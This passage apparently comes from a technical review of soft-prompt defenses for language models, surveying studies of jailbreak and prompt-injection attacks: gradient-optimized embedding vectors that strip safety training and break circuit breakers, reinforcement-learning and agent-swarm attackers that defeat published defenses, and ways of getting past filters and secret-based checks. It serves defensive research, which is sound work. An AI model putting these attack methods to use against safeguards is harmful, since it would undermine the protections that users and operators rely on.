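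Most of that protection seems to come from the protective prompt. With the full method, 93 to 96 percent of answers were harmless on three of the test sets for a version of Llama 2 without safety training. When Zhao and colleagues kept the subtraction but removed the protective prompt, the share fell to between 15 and 19 percent. When they kept the protective prompt and subtracted the logits of the model with no prompt, the share was between 68 and 92 percent.

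Zhao and colleagues describe the harmful prompt as an "embedding-level jailbreak", and someone with embedding access could use it as one. Their experiment shows that the two prompts are about equally easy to make, but not which would have the stronger effect if both were in the same input, because they never tested that. They also didn't optimize an attack against the combined system. Their jailbreak test used two fixed written prompts on Mistral 7B, and the share of harmless answers rose from 21 to 75 percent for one and from 44 to 96 percent for the other.

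### Free vectors against safety training

An attacker who leaves out the soft prompt still has to get past the model's own safety training. Schwinn and colleagues tested that training against free vectors on Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, four open models with about 7 billion weights each. They appended up to 20 vectors to a harmful request and adjusted them by gradient steps until the model started to comply. This works like PGD on images, but without a limit on the size of the change.

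The attack succeeded on every request for three of the models and on at least 99.4 percent for Vicuna. It took nine steps on average to get an agreeable opening, which Schwinn and colleagues report is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over tokens. A request counted as broken if any answer during the search complied. In one setting, the rate was only 68.5 percent when they counted just the first answer that opened as intended. They also treated any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliant, so some of the successes may have been useless answers.

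A second version of the attack trains one set of vectors for many requests at once. This is mathematically the same as prompt tuning with a harmful target, so it produces a soft prompt, as the defense does. Vectors trained on 130 requests to Llama 2 worked on 88.8 percent of the remaining requests after 30 steps. Fine-tuning the model to comply took 50 steps and four times as much memory to reach the same rate. An attacker who already has the weights therefore needs fewer resources to remove safety training by training a harmful soft prompt than by changing the weights.

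Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6 percent of 55 questions about them, compared with 34.5 percent for the original. With free vectors, the correct answer turned up for as many as 30.9 percent of the questions. The vectors account for only part of this increase, because sampling 100 answers per question without any attack recovered 27.8 percent. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights after the fine-tuning. A soft prompt doesn't change the weights, so it is even less likely to remove knowledge.

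### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known defense that tries to stop harmful output inside the model. It trains the model to divert hidden states that would lead to a harmful answer, so that the answer breaks off or turns into nonsense. When the paper tested the defense against attackers who could supply arbitrary input vectors, it found unusually low attack success rates of 15.7 percent on Mistral 7B and 9.6 percent on Llama 3 8B.

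Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the search was weak, because unrestricted continuous attacks on other kinds of neural network normally succeed every time. They switched to a more stable optimizer and a more sensible starting point, which raised the rates to 57.2 and 51.7 percent. They then had the model generate an answer after every five steps, for a total of 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful. This brought both rates to 100 percent.

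About half of the increase therefore came from a better search, and the rest from giving the attacker more chances. Both are fair for someone who owns a copy of the model and can read every answer. Manual checks didn't suggest the judge model had exaggerated the result. Of 20 answers it had marked as harmful, one was harmless, and of 20 it had marked as harmless, three were harmful.

The same attack also broke Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model every time, so circuit breakers weren't especially vulnerable to it. Schwinn and Geisler call free vectors an unrealistically strong threat for closed models and recommend them mainly as a sanity check. Their result shows that the original test with free vectors missed attacks that existed, but it doesn't settle how well circuit breakers resist text attacks. Later work has responded in part by training models on embedding-space attacks.

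### A separate control channel

A soft prompt shares one sequence with the attacker's input and competes with it for attention. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead built a new model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate channel for instructions. A second network, the encoder, reads a list of features, drawn from a vocabulary of 844, that the coming text should or shouldn't have. The part that generates text can read the encoder's output but can't change it, just as later text can't alter a soft prompt at the front of a causal model. Unlike with a soft prompt, the model learned to rely on this signal throughout pretraining. An attacker might still influence the signal indirectly, because the model predicts some of the features from the text so far. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though they expect exploiting it would take white-box access.

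Their tests concern steering rather than refusals. They told the model to work a given concept into its answers and let an attacker append input to each instruction to remove the concept. A judge model scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. The white-box attacker optimized four vectors, which were either unconstrained or limited to weighted mixtures of real token embeddings.

With free vectors, Mancelle-3B kept 81 percent of its concept score. Its scores under attack were 1.06 and 0.97, depending on how the developers supplied the features, and no rival method on other models stayed above 0.60. With mixtures it kept 91 to 92 percent, although the attack ran for four times as many steps. The most useful comparison is with two versions of Pythia, an older open model, because the developers had fine-tuned them to follow steering instructions in the prompt. They kept 73 to 85 percent of their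 score against text that another language model had refined over several rounds, but only 33 to 42 percent against optimized vectors. Evidently, a control signal in the ordinary input can look fairly robust to text attacks and still be weak against optimized vectors.

Castillo and colleagues treat the attack with free vectors as an upper bound on what text can do. The bound holds for texts of up to four tokens, if the optimizer finds the best vectors. But a text attacker can use a longer suffix, and the circuit-breaker results show how far an optimizer can fall short. These gaps are less worrying because an attacker model they trained to write 64-token suffixes removed only 2 of 37 steered concepts in one version and 1 of 33 in the other.

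Even a control channel built in from the start protects only against people who have to go through the input. Someone who runs the model can also change the vectors inside it. Mancelle-3B looks up an additional vector for each input token in 14 of its layers. A free vector doesn't correspond to any token, so the main attack estimated these additional vectors from those of real tokens. When the attacker could optimize them directly, most of the steering disappeared. Adding vectors to the model's hidden states weakened the steering about as much as it weakened other steering methods.

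Such a channel isn't available to a developer who wants to protect an existing frozen model. Mancelle-3B, which has one, also scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned Pythia on most benchmarks. Its developers attribute this to repeated training data.

### Images as a continuous channel

A model that accepts pictures gives every user something close to embedding access. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. An attacker with a copy of the model can use gradients to adjust the pixels in tiny steps, then upload the result to a public service. The encoder limits which vectors the attacker can produce, but the search is still far easier than a search over tokens. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LocalAlign* that searching over tokens makes adversarial training require more than 10,000 times as much computation.

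The usual limits on image attacks don't apply to a jailbreaker, who can upload a picture that looks like noise. They matter more for injections, where the attacker may have to hide the attack in a product photo that a person will look at. In earlier experiments on four models that accept images, image attacks produced toxic output every time. The circuit-breaker paper also ran PGD on images and found its model much more robust than an ordinary one with a written safety prompt, but that test was part of the same evaluation as an embedding attack that turned out to be too weak.

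The soft-prompt defenses for language models described so far have only been tested against text attacks. Computer vision researchers have spent several years training prompts to protect frozen models against continuous attacks. These models only classify images, so the results don't carry over directly to refusals or prompt injections, but they do show what a learned prompt can achieve when the attacker can optimize its input as easily as the defender can optimize the prompt.

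#### One pattern for every picture

In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), a different group from the developers of DefensiveToken, trained a prompt to defend a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier. The prompt is a pattern δ that the developer adds to the pixels of each image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. They trained it on images that an attacker had altered by up to 8/255 per color value. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD running for 100 steps.

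| Prompt | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0 |
| One pattern, trained on clean images only | 94.5 | 0 |
| One pattern for all images, trained on attacks | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| One pattern per class, trained separately | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| One pattern per class, trained together | 57.6 | 33.6 |

A single fixed pattern ruined the classifier and added very little robustness. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's limited capacity, since it has to counter a different alteration on each image.

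With one pattern per class, the system tries all ten on the image and picks the class with the highest confidence under its own pattern. At first this worked even worse, because the "cat" pattern pushed every image toward "cat". Penalizing patterns for doing this to images of other classes helped most, but the best version still lost more than a third of the clean accuracy.

It isn't clear whether these attacks took the prompt into account. The attacks used in training did, but the paper describes the test images as adversarial "against the victim model", which could mean the classifier without the prompt. The test may also have been too weak. For comparison, the study measured 50.6 percent accuracy under a ten-step attack for a defense that adjusts values inside the classifier. In the re-evaluation of test-time defenses by Croce and colleagues, the same type of defense kept only 5.6 percent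 accuracy.

#### When the attack ignores the prompt

A soft-prompt defense can appear far more robust than it is if the attacks used to test it are computed without the prompt. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) showed this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They put trained vectors in front of the patches and applied standard adversarial training, computing the attacks on the model without the prompt. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.2 percent on clean images and 87.6 percent under PGD attacks computed the same way. When they computed the gradient with the prompt in place, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent.

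Two of the warning signs from earlier image defenses were already present. A one-step attack that ignored the prompt reduced accuracy to 78.9 percent, further than ten steps did. In a version with prompts in every layer, a black-box attack that used only the model's answers reduced accuracy to 5.1 percent, while the white-box attack that ignored the prompts left it at 90.3 percent.

Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, but the term is an awkward fit because the gradient through the prompt worked very well. The earlier attack had computed the gradient of a different model, and the GCG test of DRO had the same flaw.

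They then trained prompts on attacks that did go through the prompt. The next table compares this training with the earlier kind and with adversarial training of the whole model. Both prompt versions have vectors in every layer and also retrain the final classifier and the step that turns patches into vectors. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Trainable numbers | Clean | PGD on the whole system | AutoAttack |
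|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, attacks ignore them | 820,000 | 94.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Prompts, attacks go through them | 820,000 | 79.1 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| All weights | 86 million | 82.4 | 53.4 | 34.8 |

The paper's summary gives a robust accuracy of about 40 percent, but the figure is half that under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The gain over the first row is still large, but clean accuracy fell by about 16 points. Training all the weights did better on every measure.

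The placement of the vectors affected accuracy considerably. With prompts only at the input and the patch step frozen, as in a typical soft-prompt defense, clean accuracy was 44.7 percent and accuracy under PGD was 15.2 percent. To rule out the number of vectors as the cause, Eskandar and colleagues fixed it at 96 and varied the placement. With all 96 at the input, accuracy was 27.3 percent on clean images and 18.3 percent on attacked ones. With 12 in each of the first eight layers, the figures were 41.1 and 25.7 percent. The researchers suspect that a prompt at the input leaves the model's vulnerable processing unchanged, whereas vectors in deeper layers modify it.

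#### Learned words for a vision-language model

OpenAI's CLIP model classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) replaced the words around the class name with trained vectors. The attacker changes the image, and the defender controls the text. For every training batch, they altered the images to fool CLIP when it used the current vectors, then updated the vectors so that CLIP would classify those images correctly.

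The test attack ran 100 steps of PGD with access to the learned prompt, so it did optimize through the prompt. The figures are percent accuracies averaged over 11 image datasets. The last row of each pair of comparisons uses no learned prompt and instead trains a new final layer on attacked images.

| Limit per color value | Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Written prompts | 45.2 | 32.1 |
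| 1/255 | Learned prompts, one per class | 73.5 | 57.1 |
| 1/255 | New final layer | 71.1 | 56.9 |
| 4/255 | Written prompts | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| 4/255 | Learned prompts, one per class | 59.4 | 27.0 |
| 4/255 | New final layer | 54.9 | 27.5 |

Even a single learned vector in place of the written words raised accuracy by about 13 points on clean images and 8.5 points under attack at the larger limit. Some of these gains came from the learned prompts having seen training images from each collection, which the written ones hadn't, so the table overstates how much robustness the prompts added. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained prompts on clean images. Compared with those, prompts trained on attacks were 3.5 to 16.8 points more accurate under attack, depending on the collection, and 1.3 to 7.9 points less accurate on clean images.

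They also depended heavily on the underlying model. The image encoder had already been adversarially trained, and Li and colleagues found that neither learned prompts nor the other lightweight methods helped an ordinary CLIP much. Similarly, a prompt for a frozen language model can strengthen an existing behavior but has trouble creating a new one.

The benefit also shrank on classes not seen in training. On ten other datasets, prompts trained on ImageNet raised accuracy under attack only from 10.3 to 12.1 percent. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) identifies this overfitting to the training classes as a general weakness of the method.

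Li and colleagues also measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the prompt. When CLIP used "a photo of a" and the attacker optimized with the same words, accuracy was 10.4 percent. It was less than one point higher when the attacker guessed a similar phrase, and 3.2 points higher when the attacker used random letters. Keeping the prompt secret therefore gave CLIP very little protection, whereas in the vision transformer, accuracy had been 86 points higher when the attacker ignored the prompt. This is probably because CLIP's prompt changes only the captions, which describe the same classes in any wording, while the transformer's prompt changes how the network processes the image. A soft prompt in a language model is more like the vision transformer's, since the user's text attends to it in every layer.

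In *MoAPT* (2025), making a learned prompt for CLIP longer did not help much. Two or four prompts of 16 vectors resisted attacks better than a single prompt of 32 or 64, by about 4 points on average. Going from two to four added only 0.3 points.

The choice of training attacks mattered more. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) saves computation by attacking the training images once and training the prompt on the stored results. Li and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, computing every attack for one written prompt, and found it much less effective than attacking the latest version of the learned prompt.

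#### Prompts that change with the image

Much of the work since 2025 adjusts the prompt separately for each image while the model is in use. *SS-TPT* (2026) describes the basic method as adapting CLIP's text prompt to the incoming image. R-TPT (2025) uses several edited copies of the image, called views, and adjusts the prompt to make the model more certain about each one. It then combines the answers, giving more weight to reliable views. SS-TPT also rates the quality of the views and uses the ratings both to adjust the prompt and to choose the answer.

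*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) introduces A-TPT, which uses the model's attention to guide the adaptation. The paper reports that A-TPT averages 58.6 percent accuracy on clean images and 40.3 percent on attacked ones across eight datasets. FARE, the strongest competing method that trains in advance, is equally accurate under attack but reaches only 42.2 percent on clean images. Cutting A-TPT's usual 64 views to 16 reduced its running time by more than 80 percent with little change in accuracy.

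Such figures are reliable only if the attack used to measure them was strong enough. As in the vision transformer study, an attacker who optimizes the image for CLIP with a fixed prompt is attacking a different system from the one that answers. An attack on the whole system has to account for how the prompt adjusts to the altered image and average over any random views. These methods also make the model more certain, which resembles the confidence-raising defense that Croce and colleagues examined. That defense stalled gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust. Combining several views can change the answer, so these methods might do better. The direct test is to compare them with a plain average of the same views, without prompt tuning, under an attack that accounts for the whole adaptation.

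## Have other safeguards held up better against adaptive attackers?

Few strong attackers have tried to break soft prompts for language models, but several teams have tested other safeguards much more rigorously. In the best-known study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

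### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

All the attackers repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring what the defended system does with them, and revising the most promising ones.

- **Gradient.** This is GCG. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used it on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again, five times per session. After many sessions, training adjusts its weights to make successful proposals likelier. It also gets to read how the defense works.
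- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the best earlier attempts, and another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The attacker's weights never change. It can send up to 800 queries per case.
- **People.** More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work. They ran the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted action. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) and utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, in percent. The median number of queries counts only the cases where the search succeeded.

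| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | Utility | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (written prompt) | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 | 47 |
| Sandwiching (written prompt) | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 | 75 |
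| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 | 56 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 | 71 |

The two written prompts, spotlighting and sandwiching, barely slowed the attacker on Gemini. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to show the model which text to trust. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the outside data, but this didn't help against one attack that presented the planted action as a required first step of that task.

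The filters are separate classifiers that screen text for attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but both it and the Protect AI filter roughly halved utility. Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but the search succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of cases. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a larger budget would break this model too.

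Defenses that fine-tune the model did no better. The search raised the ASR against Meta-SecAlign-70B from 5 to 96 percent. The reinforcement-learning attacker broke circuit breakers on every request from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It also broke StruQ in every case tested, usually by imitating a message from the system.

People did even better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. That comparison favors the contestants, because hundreds of them took part and the search ran only once per scenario. But the best contestant among those who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75 percent.

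### What the results imply for soft prompts

None of the twelve defenses is a soft prompt. The closest is RPO, which uses gradients to find protective text for a frozen model and includes newly generated attacks in its training. Reinforcement learning attacks broke RPO in 98 percent of cases, and GCG attacks broke it in 96 percent. A soft prompt is less constrained than RPO's text because its vectors need not match real tokens, so this result alone doesn't show how well a soft prompt would hold up.

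The StruQ result is more worrying. DefensiveToken uses StruQ's loss and training data, and Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of target, making the model print a fixed word. Fine-tuning can also change more in a model than a prefix can, so if fine-tuning with this loss and data fails every time against a trained attacker, five vectors trained with the same loss probably won't hold either. GCG's 48.8 percent success rate against DefensiveToken would then reflect GCG's limits more than the vectors' strength. This is an argument by analogy, though, and on one model the vectors resisted GCG better than some fine-tuned versions did. Settling the question would require running the reinforcement-learning attack on a soft prompt.

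### How an attacker learns from replies alone

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs no gradients from its target. Yin and colleagues describe the basic method in *PISmith*. For each case, the attacking model writes a group of K injections and sends them to the defended system. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the reply carries out the planted task and 0 otherwise. The method then computes how much better each attempt did than the rest of its group,

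Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes texts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and texts with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds. Then r̄ is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so Aᵢ is 3 for the successful text and −0.33 for each failure. If all ten fail, as usually happens against a strong defense, every Aᵢ is zero and the attacker learns nothing. After a rare success, the attacker tends to copy it and stop exploring.

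PISmith counters both problems. It rewards variety in the attacker's texts when variety falls too low, and the reward is larger while successes are rare. It also multiplies the Aᵢ of rare successes by up to about five. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, plain reinforcement learning averaged a single-attempt ASR of 5 percent over 13 datasets. With both changes, the same attacking model, trained on the same data, averaged 87 percent. A developer who had tested only against plain reinforcement learning could have reported a nearly perfect defense.

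*Learning to Inject* solves the problem of missing rewards in another way. It uses a second language model to judge which of two attempts is more likely to work, so the attacker can improve even when every attempt fails. The attacker has only 1.5 billion weights and sends 260 queries per case. It reached an ASR of 58 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24 percent for the best ready-made attack. On Meta-SecAlign-70B it reached 22 percent, far below what the search by Nasr and colleagues achieved on the same model, so the weaker result is probably due to the smaller attacker.

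### Why secret vectors protect little

All of these attacks treat the defended system as a black box that takes in text and returns a reply. If the system contains a soft prompt t, the rewards already include its effect, so the attacker doesn't need to know what t is, or even that it exists.

Two of the twelve defenses were designed around a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside data, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of injection. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it every time. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the outside data. Secrecy lowered the search attack's success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B by 19 points, from 95 percent with full details of how the defense works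 to 76 percent with no information about it.

Keeping a soft prompt's vectors secret mainly forces attackers to test their attacks on the live service, where the operator can limit queries and watch for suspicious ones. Those measures help little against attacks that need few queries, and the median successful search against undefended Gemini took 13. Replacing the vectors regularly may not help much either. Some suffixes from *Learning to Inject* still work on models from other companies, which presumably differ from each other more than one model does with two sets of vectors.

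It is harder for attackers to learn from replies when they can't tell whether an attack worked. In the tests of AREA, for example, a plausible system prompt in a reply might have been made up. An attacker who plants text on a web page may not see the victim's reply, but they can often open their own account with the same service and practice there.

### Later tests of other defenses

PISmith's attacker learned from 100 questions in one dataset and still succeeded on the other twelve datasets. Given ten attempts per case, it broke Meta-SecAlign-8B almost every time. Yin and colleagues also attacked seven other defenses on a small Qwen model. The defenses that preserved utility were easy to break, and the ones that resisted better did so by blocking much of the harmless text too.

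*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses, including Spotlighting, PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign. The average of each defense's highest attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The true increases may be smaller, because the adaptive attacks ran only on the cases chosen as vulnerable. Even so, the defenses that looked strongest against fixed attacks had ASRs of up to 50 percent against adaptive ones.

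One recent fine-tuning defense breaks the pattern. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, let a model answer a prompt that contains an injection and then score every token z of its answer by

log p₀(z | clean prompt) − log p(z | attacked prompt),

where p₀ is the original model and p the one in training. Tokens that the original model would have written without the injection score well, and tokens that serve the attacker score badly. Earlier methods gave one score to the whole answer, which is a poor fit when the model does the user's task and the attacker's task in the same reply.

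SecOPD's developers trained a fresh PISmith attacker against each version of Qwen3.6-27B and allowed it ten attempts per case. The attack success rate was 97.9 percent without a defense, 94.0 percent with Meta-SecAlign's method, 61.2 percent with reinforcement learning that scores whole answers, and 9.0 percent with SecOPD. SecOPD's result is the best against a trained attacker among these fine-tuning defenses, and it suggests that the training signal matters a lot. But the developers were testing their own defense. PISmith also learns only if some of its attacks succeed, so the rate may be low partly because the attacker had too few successes to learn from.

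### The strongest models against a swarm of agents

Companies now train their models to resist prompt injections, and the old tests have become too easy for these models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, notes that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1 percent of the time on attacks reused from a large public contest. It then tests whether a stronger attacker can make the models fail more often.

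The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test 20 injections, or 320 in total per case. The agents post notes for each other, see the best attempts so far, and start from a collection of strategies that worked on an older Gemini model. In each of 100 scenarios, the model is using tools to do a task, and the attack must make it call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. The unwanted actions are mostly harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so that the test measures whether a model ignores orders in outside data, not whether it recognizes crime.

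The next table gives the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded, in percent, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model.

| Defending model | After 150 queries | After 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to fool than the other models. When three older Gemini models attacked it, none had succeeded in any scenario after 150 queries. A copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios after 150 queries and 34 percent by the end. Its success rate was still rising, so more queries would probably have produced more successful attacks. The copy was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step that the user's task required, and its agents converged on promising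 ideas sooner.

These models ran without the extra safeguards Google normally puts around them, so the figures describe the models and not the finished products. In a smaller test with those safeguards on, agents running GLM-5.3 had 25 queries per case to break Gemini 3.6 Flash on AgentDojo and succeeded in 6 of 80 cases. The same attacking model had succeeded in almost nine out of ten cases with the safeguards off, but it had 150 queries and harmless goals in that test, so the whole gap can't be credited to the safeguards.

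The open models in the last three rows are the most relevant to soft-prompt defenses, because their owners can add trained vectors to them. They have plenty of room for improvement, but nobody seems to have tested DefensiveToken's method against an attacker this strong.

### Controls outside the model

A control outside the model doesn't try to make the model resist. It checks what comes out.

#### Output filters

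In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including a database access ID, in a system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and built on whatever had worked. Every defense that relied on instructions to the model eventually leaked most or all of the secrets. A written rule against revealing them lasted 49 rounds, and security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. The failures came suddenly, after long periods with almost no leaks, so a short test would have missed them.

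An output filter held throughout. It is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues count no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for pieces of the system prompt. A leak that gets past one will usually escape the other. For example, a secret spelled out letter by letter or written in a simple code would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The attacker learned from that same count, so it would get no signal that such tricks worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss encoded and reworded leaks. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

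This kind of filter can protect a password, but it can't protect instructions when a competitor needs only a summary of them. It also can't catch harmful answers that the developer is unable to list in advance.

#### Rules for actions

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules before the call takes effect, so it blocks forbidden actions even when an injection has fooled the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested it with Qwen2.5-7B on three AgentDojo workplaces. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8 percent of cases without Progent and 4.2 percent with it.

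The adaptive attack targeted the weakest part of Progent's design, the language model that writes and updates its rules. The injection presented the unwanted action as routine and already approved. It did no better than the standard attack, but it was a single, unoptimized handwritten template, and its softer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three workplaces, no attack worked even without a defense. The result is encouraging, but Progent has not yet been tested against attackers like the ones that broke the twelve defenses.

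The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

CaMeL is stricter and has the model plan its actions before it reads any outside data, so an injection can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues did not test such defenses because most of their attacks were certain to fail. But many useful tasks don't fit this scheme. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and do what it requests, the email has to influence the next action. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tried several defenses on newly generated injections. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5 percent against 17.5 percent with no defense, but completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. PromptArmor had an attack success rate of 7.5 percent and completed 90 percent of the tasks. However, these attacks did not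 adapt to the defenses. PISmith has tested PromptArmor along with other defenses, and none combined good utility with real resistance.

Rules for actions have two further gaps. An attacker may reach the goal using only actions the rules allow, for example by changing the recipient of an email the assistant was going to send anyway. The rules also don't apply to text, so they don't prevent a poisoned document from making the assistant write a misleading summary.

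### A soft prompt as one layer

A soft prompt affects the text a model writes, so it can help where rules that limit the model's actions can't. It might keep an injection from changing a summary, or make the model refuse a harmful question when no tool is involved. Against prompt leaking, it could reduce the paraphrased leaks that an output filter misses, while the filter catches exact copies.

Developers can also combine DefensiveTokens with fine-tuning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains 20 of these vectors on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Adding the vectors does not change the fine-tuned weights.

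A soft prompt may add little protection to a system that already has rules for actions. Suppose optimized attacks get past the soft prompt half the time and past the rules 4 percent of the time. If the two defenses failed independently, 2 percent of attacks would get past both. But an attacker who optimizes against the whole system looks for texts that defeat both at once, so the rate could be as high as 4 percent, the same as without the soft prompt. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when several filters ran together. Layers did help in the study by Deep and colleagues. With the output filter removed, the remaining defenses together let through only small fragments in 5,000 attacks, although each had failed badly alone.

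A layer can also be measured by how much effort it adds for the attacker. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filters raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is a nuisance for a person typing by hand but trivial for a program. *SecPO* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning defense, reports the average cost of a successful attack. There is no such figure for a soft prompt. The GCG test shows only that five vectors made an attack that almost always worked fail about half the time. The vectors also stop nearly all injections copied from elsewhere, which may be most of what an ordinary application receives.

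The vectors add almost no computation, since the model processes only five more positions. Their effect on the answers is more of a concern. Chen and colleagues found hardly any change in win rates on ordinary requests, but two later studies looked at harder cases. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested DefensiveTokens on a Llama model with attacks that players wrote for the online game Tensor Trust. The vectors halved the ASR but lowered utility by 36 points on another benchmark, SEP, which seems to measure whether the model still carries out a request when it comes from the user. Meta-SecAlign lost 12.6 points on the same measure.

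*Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) helps explain the loss. It examines how models handle text that looks like an instruction but should be treated as content, such as text to be translated. DefensiveTokens cut the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed such text from 49.2 to 1.9 percent. But the share in which the model ignored the text rose by 46 points, and the share in which it processed the text correctly fell by 12.5 points. SecAlign cut obedience just as sharply but raised correct processing by 16.8 points.

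An assistant that translates or summarizes email will process such text constantly, because emails are full of requests. With the vectors in place, it may be safe from most copied injections but leave out a colleague's request for the report by Friday.

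## Can soft prompts be trained against attackers that adapt?

Chen and colleagues trained DefensiveToken on two types of injection written in advance, and GCG then found texts that got past the vectors about half the time. The obvious remedy is to train the vectors on attacks aimed at the vectors themselves. For a soft prompt t, that means solving

min_t E[ max_{a ∈ A(x)} −log p(y | [t; x; a]) ],

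where y is the right answer to input x, A(x) is the set of texts an attacker may add, and E is the average over the training examples. This is the minimax form of adversarial training for image classifiers, with t in place of the network's weights. The attacker looks for the added text that does the most damage to the current t, and the defender picks the t whose worst case is mildest.

Even a perfect solution would only protect against texts in A(x), and nobody can compute the inner maximum over all texts, so training has to approximate it with a search. A weak search will miss strong attacks, and the training loss will then be low even if the soft prompt doesn't stop them.

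### RPO and PAT

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, give the attacker and the defender separate losses. The attacker picks the text that makes a harmful answer likeliest, and the defender then makes a refusal as likely as possible given that text. Their defense, RPO, is a suffix of 20 ordinary tokens that the system adds after the user's message. They trained it on Llama 2 with 25 harmful requests, alternating between two steps:

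1. **Attack.** With the current suffix in place, attack each request with GCG, with PAIR (where a language model rewrites the request after each reply) and with a fixed role-play prompt from a website for sharing jailbreaks. Keep whichever makes the harmful answer likeliest.
2. **Defend.** Improve the suffix with token swaps, much as GCG does, but lower the loss for a refusal instead.

The attack step ran only once every 50 steps of a 500-step run, so the attacker chose among three methods about ten times, which is far less than maximizing over all texts.

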